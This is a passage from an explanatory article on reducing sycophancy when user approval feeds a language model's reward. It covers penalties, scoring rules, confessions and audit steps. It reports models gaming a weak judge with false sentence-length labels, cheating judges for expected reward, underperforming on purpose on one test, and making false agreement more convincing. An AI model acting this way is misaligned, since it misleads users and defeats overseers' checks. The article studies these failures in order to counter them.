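A(y) is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above the base model's rate is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

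As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and corrections. In the muscle example, λ is 0.3, the difference between the 0.8 acceptance rate for agreement and the 0.5 rate for corrections. With the penalty in place, the model still agrees 30% of the time, however hard the developer optimises.

Many other policies would also keep agreement at 30%, including one unaffected by the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of these, theirs is the closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced. The penalty changes only the balance between agreeing answers and corrections. Within each group, the most popular answers still become more likely relative to the others, by as much as they would have without the penalty, so the developer keeps whatever else the model learns from the reward.

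That is also a weakness, because the penalty can keep the model from agreeing more often while its false agreement becomes much more convincing. In the earlier example, one agreeing answer in fifty convinces every user, and users accept the rest half the time. At β = 10, a penalty of only 0.037 holds agreement at 30%. But the answers that convince everyone grow from 2% of the agreeing answers to 75%, and users accept 88% of the false agreement they see, up from 51%.

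The penalty also requires software that can recognise both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. Agreement is often implicit, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit the software's mistakes. They call their remedy still theoretical, since they have proved what it would do under exact optimisation but haven't trained a model with it.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score how sycophantic an answer was, and subtracted that score from the reward. They then had a model comment on 300 poems and kept the highest-reward comment out of up to 32 for each poem. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under the original reward, but less under the corrected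 one. They didn't train a model on the corrected reward, and they caution that probes can be brittle.

### Scoring facts separately

Meta found that its model for predicting heart reactions was probably useful only for tone and style. A developer could use uptake to judge only tone and usefulness, and check the claims with fact-checkers, experts or an answer key.

An answer key can also be used to reward honest confidence, through a proper scoring rule. This is a way of scoring stated confidence under which the best policy is to state the true chance of being right. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. For a model that is right 70% of the time:

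- Saying 70% costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.
- Saying 100% costs 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 on average.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model one point for each right answer and subtracted the Brier score. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, its accuracy was almost the same as that of a model rewarded only for being right (62.1% against 63.0%), but its calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was much lower (0.03 against 0.37). On other kinds of question, its calibration error was lower but still large (0.21 against 0.46).

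The two parts of this reward have to be in the right proportion. A model that is right with probability p, and states p as its confidence, earns p − p(1 − p) on average. That equals p², so an answer more likely to be right always earns more. Without the point for being right, the model earns −p(1 − p) on average, and it can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

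This happened when Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to almost zero. They also tried a reward that kept the point for a right answer but doubled the weight of the Brier score. Under that reward, a model scores better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below one half. On one set of questions, the model trained this way got 53% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for being right. On a set of maths problems, its accuracy was close to zero. The models trained on these flawed rewards sometimes gave the honest but not very helpful answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

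Separating facts from tone is difficult because tone also conveys confidence. A model could state a confidence of 60% and still write in the assured style that people reward. If developers train the style for uptake, the wording can undo what the model learned from the scoring rule. They would have to score hedges and emphasis as part of the factual answer.

### Rewards that need no answer key

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, rewarded a model's answers without using an answer key or human reactions. They gave the model true-or-false questions in which the user had already stated a view. For each question, it wrote 64 responses, each containing an answer and a guess at how the 64 answers would split. An answer received a higher reward if it was more common than the guesses had predicted. For example, if every guess was that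 20% of the answers would be "false" and 40% were, "false" would receive log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and "true" would receive log(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. Each response also received a higher reward if its guess was accurate.

After training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure from the user on 4% of questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the right answers worked about as well. But three of the four other models showed little or no improvement on the same test. Rewarding only the guesses also reduced sycophancy, even though that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why. At best, the method brings out what a model has already learned, so it wouldn't correct a misconception that all 64 answers share.

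OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another way to reward honesty without an answer key. After answering a request, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a second output, called a confession. The confession listed what the answer should have done, whether it had done so, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty. That score never affected the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

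In one experiment, a weak judge scored both a model's main answers and its confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted almost every failure.

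*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might trick a judge in its answer but be honest with the same judge in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. In the confession, denying the trick might also work half the time, but admitting it has a higher expected reward because the model can easily point to the trick and the judge can readily confirm it.

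Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Most of these failures came from real confusion. In the 2026 follow-up, training generally made the model more likely to state outright that it had failed. The model appeared to do worse on one test that gave it a reason to score badly on purpose, where it often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain why. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that looked for signs of what had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped.

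Confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it, so a flattering answer would still get its thumbs-up. Confessions may also miss the falsehoods that training on persuasion produces, because when Wei and colleagues trained models as prosecutors, the models became worse at recognising their own inventions as false. And a company would have to keep confessions from users until they had rated the answer. Otherwise a reassuring confession would raise the answer's rating, and training would again reward the model for hiding its faults.

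*Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, which could make the model worse at its job. It instead trains honest reporting into add-on weights that stay switched off while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing weights, since the model may then have better access to whatever led to its answer.

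### Rewarding acceptance only when it is deserved

Uptake can also stay in the reward if acceptance counts in a model's favour only when the answer is right. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions several times each. A second model, acting as a listener, saw each response with the answer blanked out and decided from the wording whether to accept it. Training ranked accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally high, rejected right answers lower, and accepted wrong answers lowest.

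Five people then judged answers to questions they didn't know the answers to:

| | Answers judged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79 | 31 | 32 |
| After training | 78 | 30 | 17 |

The false acceptance rate fell from 76% to 41%, if refusals to answer count as wrong. Total uptake also fell, from 80% to 60%, so a team that measured only uptake would have rejected the better model.

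The trained model hedged more and declined to answer about a quarter of trivia questions, up from under 1%. On a separate test of common misconceptions, its share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while its share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. A model trained on correctness alone gave truthful answers 39% of the time. The first model's high-confidence answers could also be rude. When asked which month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The human test was small, and the method needs an answer key during training.

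Developers can also help people judge the answer. They can train a critic to point out flaws, have two models debate, or train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, which is called prover-verifier training. Each of these should face the same test as LACIE, which is whether people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A critic that made people doubt everything would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers without helping them tell which answers are right.

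### A procedure for a team that wants to use uptake

1. Choose signals from situations where users can see mistakes soon, such as an edit that survives a test run. Use other signals, such as a thumbs-up for tax advice, only for tone.

2. Audit a random sample of accepted outputs, using checkers who don't know how users reacted. If 16% of 300 accepted answers turn out to be wrong, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Sample more heavily from users who may be easy to exploit, because a group that makes up 2% of users will supply only about six of the 300.

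3. Track the false acceptance rate beside uptake. This means auditing some rejected outputs as well, because the rate is a share of all wrong answers, including those that people rejected. If both uptake and false acceptance rise, don't count the change as an improvement until the audit shows that people are acting on fewer errors.

4. Cap the weight of uptake in the reward. Suppose approval can add at most w, and a fact-checker subtracts 1 for every false claim it catches. If it catches one false claim in five, a popular falsehood costs 0.2 on average, so w has to stay below 0.2. A cap won't prevent every side effect, since Meta's chatbot was already saying goodbye too often at a weight of 0.1.

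5. Set honesty tests before training starts, and let a failure block the launch however well the model does with users. Ask the same question with and without a hint about what the user believes, and check whether the model reports its own failed tool calls. Include conversations like those in the training data, with vulnerable users among them, because the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often passed standard tests. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the GPT-4o update.
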